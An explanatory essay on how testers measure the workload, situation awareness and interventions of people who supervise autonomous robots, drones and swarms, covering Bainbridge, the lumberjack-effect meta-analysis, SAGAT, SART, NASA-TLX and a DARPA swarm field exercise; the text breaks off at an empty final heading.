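# Testing the human side of autonomous systems: operator workload, situation awareness and intervention

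## What is tested when a person supervises an autonomous system

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks people have handed over to them, such as self-driving cars, drones that fly their own routes, and missile batteries that track and engage targets. Most still have a person who starts the machine, watches it, responds when it signals for help, or takes over when it fails. Engineers call this person the operator, whether she rides on board or works remotely. Safety depends partly on her, so testing the machine alone leaves out part of the system.

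Human systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing, testing and maintaining a system so that its people and technology together can do the task safely and well. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration* page divides the field into seven domains: manpower (the number of people a system needs), personnel (the abilities they must bring to it), training, human factors engineering, health and safety at work, protection from attack, and living conditions. Supervising autonomous machines belongs mostly to human factors engineering, which fits equipment to human abilities. But manpower determines how many machines each person watches, and training determines what that person can still do by hand.

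General Maxwell Thurman worried that the U.S. Army developed weapons without enough thought for the soldiers who would use them. At his request, the U.S. Army Research Institute worked backwards through the development of four weapon systems to see where someone could have influenced the process. According to the U.S. Army's *Human Systems Integration* (2014), Thurman set up a directorate for "Manpower and Personnel Integration", or MANPRINT, in 1986, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense adopted the idea a year later under its present name, human systems integration. (The National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) puts the start of MANPRINT in 1984.) The problem persisted. The National Research Council cites military command vehicles whose crews were supposed to work on the move, a requirement the developers had to drop late in the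 programme because vibration and motion sickness made it unacceptable.

### In, on and out of the loop

What testers examine depends on the operator's role, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes three. An operator is in the loop when the machine cannot go ahead without her approval, as when a navigation app proposes a faster route and waits for the driver to accept it. For this role, testers check whether the interface presents the recommendation clearly and gives the operator enough information to judge it. A driver who taps "accept" every time without looking at the map isn't judging the routes, so a tester might have the app propose some bad routes and count how many the driver rejects.

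In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The guidebook's example is a person who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down if something looks wrong. Testers have to check both whether the system detects an anomaly and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds well to the alert, because either can fail while the other works.

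When a robot vacuum cleaner runs in an empty flat, its owner is out of the loop. Testers then check whether the machine works reliably and stays within the owner's instructions. There is no operator performance to measure during the run, although the owner gave the instructions beforehand and will discover any failure, such as a stuck machine, on returning home.

One machine may move between all three roles. The Department of Defense describes a driverless ground vehicle that navigates clear roads unsupervised, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a control room, where a remote operator guides it through the one open lane. Testers therefore need to examine the handovers, and also the case in which the system relies on a human to step in and nobody does. Ordinary safety reviews can miss faults of this kind. In a hazard analysis described in the guidebook, Bowers and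 Thomas (2023) examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, which had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some of the procedures for passing control between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was possibly unsafe itself.

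### Workload, situation awareness and intervention

Workload means the demands of a task relative to the operator's mental, physical and time resources, so the same four alarms may overload a tired novice but not a rested expert. Situation awareness (SA) means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what happens next. An intervention is any act by which an operator corrects, stops or takes over from an autonomous system. Testers judge whether it was the right act and whether it came within the time budget, which is the interval between a warning and the moment when it is too late to act.

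Suppose a supervisor watches three delivery robots from a desk. Robot A gets stuck at a kerb, and she starts to steer it free manually. Meanwhile, robot C's camera fails as the robot rolls towards a road, and a warning appears on her other screen 20 seconds before the robot will reach the traffic. Because she is looking at robot A, she takes 14 seconds to notice the warning. She needs another 5 seconds to work out which robot it concerns and where that robot is heading, and 2 more to press "stop". By then, 21 seconds have passed since the warning appeared, and robot C is already in the road.

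The figures are invented, but in any such test the time the supervisor takes to notice, understand and act, plus the time the machine takes to respond, has to fit inside the time budget. Her workload was high because two jobs fell due at once. Her situation awareness failed at the first step, perception, so for 14 seconds she believed that robot C was fine. Her intervention was correct but late. A tester who examined only the robot would pass it, because it detected the fault and raised the warning on schedule. One who had only her response time would conclude that she was slow. Neither would have reason to consider the likely remedies, which include a louder alarm, a second supervisor, or a robot that stops by itself when it cannot see.

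An operator with too little to do may miss a warning just as an overloaded one may, for example on a night shift when three hours pass without a call from a robot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Half an hour is best read as a rule of thumb, since the research dates from 1950 and real jobs vary. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), also warns against automating so much that users become bored or underloaded. The obvious remedies don't work well. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the computer. A low workload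 score is therefore not in itself a reason to pass a system.

### Bainbridge's argument

People who watch automation instead of doing the task become slower and worse at noticing and correcting its failures. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is confusing because the people affected are usually "on the loop", meaning that they are supervising the system and can stop it, but they have lost track of what is happening.

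Bainbridge gave the classic account of why this happens, in a paper about process plants and flight decks. In her account, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection" of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and gets little support for them. These tasks include handling abnormal situations, which is the hardest part of the job.

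Operators who only monitor a system also lose practice at controlling it. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. This physical skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Knowledge of the process fades too, and operators who have only ever monitored may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have that time, and because something has gone wrong, the task calls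 for more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

A firm installs a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault from the operator by compensating for it until it no longer can. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

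Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" draws on other people's studies and on plant experience, and reports no experiment of its own. She suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is not possible, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. She saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not supply a reliable automatic response to such failures, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her reasoning also raises a problem for testers, because volunteers fresh from training who expect a failure and meet it in the first ten minutes will probably handle it better than the same people after six quiet months.

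*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to human factors engineering. Its practitioners tend to treat variation in how people work as a problem to eliminate or control, yet few of their remedies, from procedures to automation, would work if people did not adapt. The National Research Council also listed the habit of seeing people as error-prone weak links among the reasons designs fail. A test that records only the operator's mistakes will miss the times she kept the system from failing.

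### Three kinds of evidence

Instruments can record behaviour and physiology, such as button presses, response times, eye movements and heart rate. These measures can give a second-by-second account without interrupting the work, but only response times can be compared directly with a time budget. They are much weaker evidence of the operator's mental state. An eye tracker can show that the supervisor's gaze crossed the warning about robot C, but not that she took it in. A raised heart rate may be due to overload, fright or having just climbed the stairs.

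Many questionnaires collect ratings from the operator, as NASA-TLX does for workload. Some have right and wrong answers, as in SAGAT, where researchers freeze a simulation and quiz the operator on what is happening. The scores can be used to compare designs or crews, but ratings depend on the operator's memory and candour. Careful wording also cannot reveal to operators what they missed, so a supervisor who never noticed a warning may well rate her awareness as excellent.

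Interviews are the best of the three methods for finding out why a supervisor acted as they did. The supervisor might explain that the same warning had come up forty times that week and had been false every time. That would suggest calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the system performs in the current conditions, rather than overload. Interviews cannot establish how many seconds something took or how often it happens across a workforce, and people make their accounts neater afterwards. Their explanations therefore need checking against the logs, in this case by counting the false alarms.

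The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for humans working with autonomous machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It also says that reaction time and accuracy may not capture human performance when many systems work together.

### Kinds of test

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults. Operational testing puts typical users in realistic conditions to judge whether the system does its job. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental tests of aircraft centre on safety of flight and technical specifications, while operational tests centre on tactics and operating concepts. Operators are naturally part of operational tests, and the argument for involving them sooner is largely financial. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled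 Systems* (2025) recommends testing human systems integration and calibrated trust during development "to avoid costly rework".

Human-in-the-loop simulation can serve either purpose. Real people operate a simulated system, so testers can measure their behaviour in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage. Despite its name, the method also suits operators on the loop. The simulation has to respond to what the operators do. A supervisor's "stop" would have no effect on a recording of robot C, but in a live simulation a late stop may cause a collision and a new alarm, changing what she has to deal with over the next ten minutes.

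Engineers make the same demand when they test machines. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) lays out a sequence of tests that runs from software simulation through the flight processor and physical hardware to orbit. At each stage, the machine's decisions should affect what it encounters next. The framework covers only the machine's reasoning and acting, and leaves the testing of "collaboration and interaction" to future work. That limit is fair for the paper's case study, a controller that points a satellite, but it would be a serious gap for any system that a person supervises.

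A system-level trial tests people, machine and procedures together and judges them by the outcome of the task or mission. In *Human Systems Integration*, Schwartz, Handley and colleagues give the example of an air defence radar. The overall measure might be the probability of detecting a target, with separate measures beneath it for the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify what it shows. They add that the human alone typically has no mission-level measure, because success comes from the combination. This is reasonable, but the overall result may not show how well the supervisor performed. If the three delivery robots complete 98 per cent of their trips, the supervisor may have coped well, or perhaps no two robots happened to need her at once.

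In 2007, the National Research Council listed the lack of adequate human-system integration metrics for pass/fail reviews and system-level evaluation among the causes of failed designs. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) still finds that testing has concentrated on the technical artifact and neglected how it fits together with its operators. Yet measuring the human part can decide what happens to a system. When the telephone company NYNEX was evaluating a new workstation for its operators, analysts modelled the work keystroke by keystroke and showed that the new design would make the operators less productive. A test of the workstation alone could not have shown this. The National Research Council reports that the analysis and the decisions that followed were credited with saving $2 million a year. The questions for any autonomous system with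 a human operator are therefore whether anyone measured the human part and whether the measurement changed the verdict on the system.

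## Laboratory experiments on watching automation, and how situation awareness is measured

Bainbridge argued from experience in industrial plants that people who only watch a machine become worse at taking over from it. Psychologists have since tested this in laboratories, usually by giving volunteers a computer task, automating part of it and then withdrawing the automation. In 1995, Mica Endsley and a colleague, Kiris, published one of the most cited of these experiments.

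### When the automation stops

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarises an experiment by Endsley and Kiris that compared five ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. With no automation, the person decided and acted alone. With "decision support", the computer made suggestions, but the person still decided and acted. With "consensual AI", the computer decided and acted only if the person agreed, so the person was in the loop. With "monitored AI", the computer went ahead unless the person vetoed its choice, which put the person on the loop. With full automation, the person did nothing. When the automation failed, the percentage of correct responses was highest where people had been working manually and lowest where they had been using full automation.

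Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that operators also understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. (They credit the finding to another paper that Endsley published in 1995, but their description fits this experiment.) The loss was in comprehension, the second of the three levels of situation awareness. Testers who ask only what is on the screen would miss this loss, because a drone supervisor might read every figure correctly and still not realise that together they mean the drone cannot get home.

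Other laboratories had similar results. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites Wickens and Kessel, who found that operators removed from control reacted more slowly and responded less accurately. It also cites Carmody and Gluckman, who found that understanding fell sharply at higher levels of automation in complex tasks.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), 30 students played a game in which coloured boxes drifted towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Players earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so players had to choose between them. Kaber and Endsley split the work into four functions (monitoring the screen, generating possible strategies, selecting one and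 carrying it out) and assigned each function to the human, the computer or both. This produced ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the game. The experimenters kept failures and freezes in separate trials so that a freeze couldn't give anyone a rest or a hint just before a failure.

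The most boxes got past students under manual control. Students dealt with the most boxes when they worked out the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, which gave them its plans to read as well. Kaber and Endsley attributed the drop to possible overload.

### Pooling the experiments

Single experiments like these are small, and they disagree. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them pooled 18 studies, all comparing different degrees of automation (DOA). The degree rises when a machine does more of one stage of the work or takes on later stages. For example, a drone's software might only collect data, or it might also interpret the data, choose an action and carry it out.

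The researchers ranked the conditions within each study by amount of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that there was no consistent trend.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
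|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person must take over by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it was working but did harm when it stopped. Wickens and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The benefit in routine operation is the best supported of the five results. The fall in awareness only just reached statistical significance, and the fall in rated workload narrowly missed it.

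The trade-off looked steepest in six studies where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This would help a designer decide whether a drone should only point out an obstacle or also pick the new route. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is tentative.

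The awareness results were the most mixed. Awareness fell with automation in five studies, showed no trend in four and rose in two. The correlation between automation and awareness was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and +0.60 in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, in which Endsley and Kaber (1999) appear to report the box game at greater length. The players' workload ratings also rose with automation, which doesn't fit the explanation that automation freed their attention in a game with too many boxes. The meta-analysis also counted several things as awareness: answers to questions during a freeze, people's ratings of themselves, and mistakes such as following the computer's bad advice. These measures don't always agree, so some of the variation between studies may come from how awareness was measured.

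In most of the 18 studies, the participants were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. According to Wickens and colleagues, the operators tested the plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures, either manually or at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse and scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model".

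Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant had failed, but the automation meant to help the crew kept working, and good automation should help with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. Their objection seems right, and it matters for test design, because a trial in which the automation works throughout cannot show how well the operator copes without it.

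Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure. Operators had to say which plant readings mattered most, but someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and it had no measure of routine performance. The operators themselves rated out-of-the-loop problems as worse with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues wanted those ratings to count for more. This complaint is weaker, because such ratings are poor evidence of what people know.

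The reply concedes that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that whether the effect holds there remains an open question. In an earlier response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning expressed reservations about using experiments like these to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. On that view, a result from a box game is a reason to test for the same problem in a control room, but not a substitute for that test.

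### Asking operators what they know

Testers can find out whether an operator knows what is happening by asking her. The best-known method for this is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Testers first have to decide what the operator needs to know, and Green and colleagues recommend doing this with a goal-directed task analysis. Testers interview experts about the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on. The testers then write questions about that information.

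Take a supervisor who is watching a drone inspect a power line. Her questions might be these:

- Perception: What is the drone's altitude now?
- Comprehension: Does the drone have enough battery to finish the line and return in this wind?
- Projection: If nobody intervenes, will the drone enter the closed airspace by the hospital within two minutes?

With SAGAT, the simulation stops at a moment she cannot predict and her screens go blank. She answers from memory, and the simulation resumes. Testers compare her answers with the simulator's record, which contains the altitude and lets them work out the other two. They need to decide beforehand how large an error to accept, such as ten metres for altitude. They also need many freezes, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The score is the percentage of correct answers, which testers can calculate separately for each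 level of awareness.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues published in 1995, testers ask similar questions while the work continues. A signal alerts the supervisor to a waiting question. She accepts it when she has time, and testers measure how long she takes to answer correctly. Her screens stay on, so she can look up the altitude. The method is based on the idea that a good supervisor need not remember every number if she knows where to find it. A quick answer does not show whether she already knew the altitude or found it at a glance.

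Each method may disturb the awareness it is meant to measure. A freeze breaks the operator's concentration, and the questions may reveal what she ought to be watching. Once the testers have asked about the hospital airspace, she will probably monitor it more closely. Blank screens also penalise an operator who sensibly relies on the display instead of memorising numbers. SPAM avoids the break but adds a second task, which is most burdensome when she is busiest. Because she can postpone a question until things calm down, her answers may show what she knew after a crisis rather than during it. Testers could record how long she takes to accept each question, but that delay reflects her workload more than her awareness.

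Endsley compared the two methods in a review published in 2021, and Bakdash and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis in 2022. Green and colleagues conclude from them that both methods are reliable and predict performance similarly well. The compatible result from another team is useful because Endsley was reviewing her own method alongside a rival. Either method might still disturb the operator's work. A test team can check this for its own system by running some trials without questions and comparing operators' performance.

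The length of the event also matters. If a drone has ten seconds to avoid a collision, freezing the simulation changes the emergency, and the supervisor probably won't take a SPAM question until the emergency is over. Testers could still freeze the simulation just before the emergency starts to find out what the supervisor knew at that point.

Neither method measures whether a supervisor would do the right thing. Green and colleagues describe the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, meaning that knowing more makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Testers therefore should not infer good awareness from a good outcome. For example, a supervisor who recalls every drone at the first sign of rain may have a spotless record even if she knows very little about where her drones are.

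### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use. After a trial, the operator rates ten items in three groups. *Demand* covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. *Supply* covers how alert she was, how well she concentrated, how she divided her attention and how much mental capacity she had to spare. *Understanding* covers the quantity and quality of the information she had and how familiar the situation was. Testers add up the ratings for understanding and supply and subtract those for demand:

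SART score = understanding + supply − demand

SART measures perceived awareness, which is closer to confidence than to knowledge, because nothing in this formula depends on what was actually happening. Two supervisors could give identical ratings even if only one of them knew that the drone was heading for the hospital.

Green and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley in which SART scores did not predict how well people answered objective questions. Across many studies, SART predicted mission performance only weakly. Critics also say that it largely measures workload, because two of its three parts concern the demands on the operator's attention and how much attention she has available.

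Perceived awareness still matters because a supervisor who is wrong may check again if uneasy, but has no reason to if confident. Testers who collect both kinds of score can look for people who rate themselves highly but answer badly. With SART alone, they cannot tell these people from those who know what is going on.

### Monitoring hazards around a car and a drone

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University watched a simulated self-driving vehicle and a simulated drone. In each trial, the vehicle or drone travelled by itself for about ten seconds. After a tone, up to three others converged on it at 15 metres per second. They could come from eight positions on one plane on the ground, or from 14 positions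 at three heights in the air.

Participants watched through four camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or had both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. Everyone tried all six combinations of vehicle and interface, three times each. After each trial, they reported the number, direction and order of the hazards, then filled in SART and the workload questionnaire NASA-TLX. They did not have to steer or stop anything, and they had unlimited time to answer.

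| Vehicle and interface | Average SART score | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, cameras only | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Ground, vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Ground, cameras and vest | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone, cameras only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone, cameras and vest | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. They rated their awareness higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on, than with cameras alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is "sufficient for hazard awareness" and that it improves awareness without adding to workload.

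That goes further than the results allow. Participants felt more aware with the screens off and a vest buzzing than with four camera views, but this doesn't show that they knew more. Their awareness could have been tested objectively, since they reported hazards aloud and the simulator had a record of the actual hazards, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracy scores for those reports.

The interfaces also differed in more than whether they used touch or sight. The vest signalled the position of each hazard, whereas participants had to find it for themselves on the cameras. An arrow on the screen might have helped just as much. The claim about workload is shaky too, because by the researchers' own calculation, the study had only about a 39 per cent chance of detecting a workload difference of the size they observed between the interfaces.

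The separate parts of SART are more informative than the total. With cameras only, moving from the ground vehicle to the drone lowered participants' ratings for understanding, which took about 2.1 points off the total, but raised their ratings for supply, the attention they brought to the task, which added about 2.4. The total fell because they rated the drone scenario as more demanding, which took off about 5.6 points. A drop in "awareness" that comes from higher demand ratings is hard to tell apart from a rise in workload.

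Wang and colleagues found that SART demand correlated with NASA-TLX workload in all six conditions, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90, and they interpret this as a stable link between awareness and workload. A simpler explanation is that the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. The researchers cite a study of control room operators in which SART's demand and supply ratings grouped with NASA-TLX's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, but its understanding ratings did not. Their advice to report demand, supply and understanding separately is sound, and it applies to any test that uses SART.

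### When nothing can be frozen

In a live field test, nobody can stop the drone halfway along the power line while the operator fills in a form, because real aircraft are in the air and other people depend on her. Green and colleagues, who advise the Pentagon on testing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, say that field tests of military systems mostly rely on questionnaires, and that these are inadequate where awareness is a critical part of the system. Operators typically complete them after long missions, when they are tired and have begun to forget what happened.

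One solution is to ask the questions outside the main trial. Some of the operators can fly a realistic mission in a simulator, or take part in what Green and colleagues call an excursion, a short, more tightly controlled exercise alongside the main test. An excursion lasts less than a day and includes pauses for questions, and the testers know the right answers because they set up the scenario. These settings are less realistic than the main trial, so an operator who answers well on a quiet afternoon might not do so on the third night of the full exercise.

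Observer ratings can stay in the main trial. The U.S. Army has a scale on which experts rate a platoon leader's awareness from his behaviour, and there is some evidence that its scores agree with those from objective questions and predict performance. It was developed for infantry fighting in built-up areas, so a team testing drone supervisors would have to write new items and check that they work. Observers also see only what an operator does, so they may not be able to tell whether an operator who sits still is following closely or thinking about something else.

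Computer logs have the same weakness but give exact times. If the testers make the drone drift slowly off course and record when the supervisor opens the map, a prompt response suggests that she noticed, although she may have been opening the map every minute out of habit. The testers therefore need to choose the behaviour in advance and check, preferably in a simulator with SAGAT questions, whether it indicates awareness. Eye trackers and heart monitors can also run throughout a mission, but they give weak evidence of what a person knows, are expensive, and produce medical data that somebody has to protect.

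Green and colleagues' most original suggestion is to score the reports that soldiers make anyway, which avoids interrupting them with artificial questions. Commanders send out lists of what they most need to know, called essential elements of information, and operators report back on them. If the testers placed the targets themselves, they can check the reports against the truth. For example, if there are 50 items to find and a drone operator reports on 40 of them, 36 correctly, she has covered 80 per cent of the list and answered 72 per cent of it correctly. The testers can use the radio log to see how long each report took.

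The method is still a proposal, and Green and colleagues stress that it needs validation. A report may be missing because of the camera or the radio, so the score reflects both the operator and her equipment. Commanders also ask mainly about the enemy and the terrain, whereas a supervisor who is out of the loop may have lost track of her own machine. A test team could have the command post also ask, during normal radio traffic, how long the drone can stay up or where it will go if it loses its signal. These would effectively be SPAM questions, and the team would have to watch for the workload they add.

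## One commander and more than a hundred robots: measuring workload in a field exercise

In the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had teams of engineers build swarms of air and ground robots for missions in cities. The final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a U.S. Army base. One team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured the workload of the person commanding its swarm. The researchers could not pause a mission with dozens of drones in the air, so they used body sensors and short spoken ratings. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the results and concludes that one person can.

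### How one person commanded the swarm

The robots were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. DARPA had put printed tags around the town to represent civilians, enemies, explosives and clues, and the robots read them with their cameras. Some tags could also disable a robot that came too close, and the robot then had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it. The commander had to use the clues to find and secure a valuable target.

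The commander worked out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The commander gave orders called tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and software picked suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and nobody steered them by hand. The team had also written mission plans that combined many tactics, so the commander could send out dozens of robots with a few signals. The commander could also choose individual robots, but this took longer.

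Other people did much of the remaining work. They swapped batteries, monitored safety in the field, ran the software that passed on the orders, and told the commander what the team wanted next.

The figure of 100 also includes simulated robots. On 16 November, the commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. The next day the team planned to use 118 real vehicles, but its radio network kept failing. The largest swarm, with 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, had two commanders. Simulated robots added to the commander's work because they looked much the same in the headset and took the same orders, but they never got stuck behind one another, as the real ones often did.

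The team ran 20 shifts and collected data in 12. Only two people took turns as commander, and both were developers of the system who had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results can show that the job is possible, but not how well a newly trained soldier would do it.

### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

Researchers most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that operators fill in after a task. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on 16 experiments in which participants rated ten factors related to workload. The experiments ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished questionnaire has six scales.

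In the full procedure, the operator also compares the scales in pairs. Six scales make 15 pairs, and in each pair she picks the one that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, so each weight lies between 0 and 5 and together they add up to 15. The overall score is a weighted average:

Workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose the supervisor of the three delivery robots fills in the questionnaire after a bad shift:

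| Scale | What she rates | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Her own success (a high rating means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Stress and annoyance | 50 | 1 | 50 |
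| Total | | | 15 | 990 |

Her score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. The unweighted average of the six ratings is lower, at 51.7, because the low rating for physical demand counts as much as the high one for mental demand.

*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reports that leaving out the weights is the most common change researchers make, even though the full procedure takes little time on modern survey software. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), for example, used unweighted scores. Participants guided a simulated flock either by direct remote control or through a robot that herded it, and their average workload was 11.87 with direct control and 9.66 with the robot, on a 21-point scale. According to the paper, the robot may mainly have reduced mental demand and effort, while the time limits stayed the same. If so, a plain average of all six scales makes the benefit look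 smaller than it was on those two. The usability firm MeasuringU reports that the unweighted score has been more sensitive to differences in workload than the weighted one in some comparisons and less sensitive in others.

The weights also have problems. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2022), in *Weight watchers*, point out that operators cannot directly say that two scales matter equally, because they must choose one scale from each pair. The six scales also cannot all have the same weight, since that would be 2.5 and the weights are whole numbers. A scale that loses every comparison gets a weight of zero, so the supervisor in the example could have rated physical demand at 100 and still scored 66.

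Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, make the more basic criticism that the ratings can't properly be averaged. A supervisor who rates three shifts at 40, 60 and 80 has ranked them, but she hasn't shown that the two steps between them are equal, as an average assumes. Averaging also adds frustration to time pressure as though both were measured in the same unit.

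*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* contains a reply to doubts of this sort. On this view, researchers define workload by the procedure they use to measure it, so there is no separate quantity for the questionnaire to measure wrongly, and they can judge the score by whether it is useful. This defence is reasonable when the same crew compares two control rooms and one consistently scores lower. It does not justify a fixed limit, such as treating every score above 60 as overload, unless somebody has shown that operators start to fail at that score. Even comparisons between studies are doubtful, because the layout of the scales and the rounding of answers vary, which *Design Matters* (2025) warns may bias the results.

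Adams and colleagues asked the commander for ratings about every ten minutes during the mission, because a single questionnaire at the end of a three-hour shift also couldn't show when the commander had been overloaded. The commander rated five kinds of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical), along with stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. After the exercise, each commander divided 100 points among the five kinds to show how much each had mattered. Kinds could tie, and one commander gave speech and physical workload 15 points each.

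### Secondary tasks and physiological measures

Testers can also estimate workload by giving the operator a second, less important task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If she responds promptly while watching two robots but misses half the tones while watching four, she probably has less attention to spare with four. The second task can reveal this even when her main work still looks perfect. However, like the questions in SPAM, it adds to her load, and some operators will neglect the robots to catch the tones. The method also works only if the two tasks compete for the same abilities, because a supervisor may hear every tone and still have no time to look at another screen.

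In the field, testers would rather not distract someone responsible for real drones. But the spoken ratings worked somewhat like a secondary task, although Adams and colleagues did not design them as one. On 17 November, a distraction made the commander miss the rating due at 12:40, just when the sensors indicated a high workload. The missed rating is a gap in the data, but a tester who treated the question as a secondary task would count it as evidence of high load.

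Physiological measures don't require the operator to answer questions. Mental effort can raise the heart rate, make the intervals between beats more regular, and change breathing, speech, pupil size and sweating. But a fast heartbeat may have other causes, such as stress. In an experiment with people directing robot swarms, *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) treats heart rate and the skin's electrical response as signs of stress, and uses NASA-TLX to measure workload.

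The OFFSET exercise shows how hard it is to separate stress from workload. DARPA had invited important visitors to watch the shift on 16 November, and about 15 minutes before it began, the commander rated stress at 7 out of 7. At the start of the shift, the algorithm estimated physical workload at 61 out of 100, though the commander had not been active enough to explain that figure. Adams and colleagues attribute it to stress, which affects heart rate and breathing. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because twelve minutes into the shift the commander rated stress just as high as at the start, yet the physical estimate had dropped to 18.

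### What the algorithm measured and what it filled in

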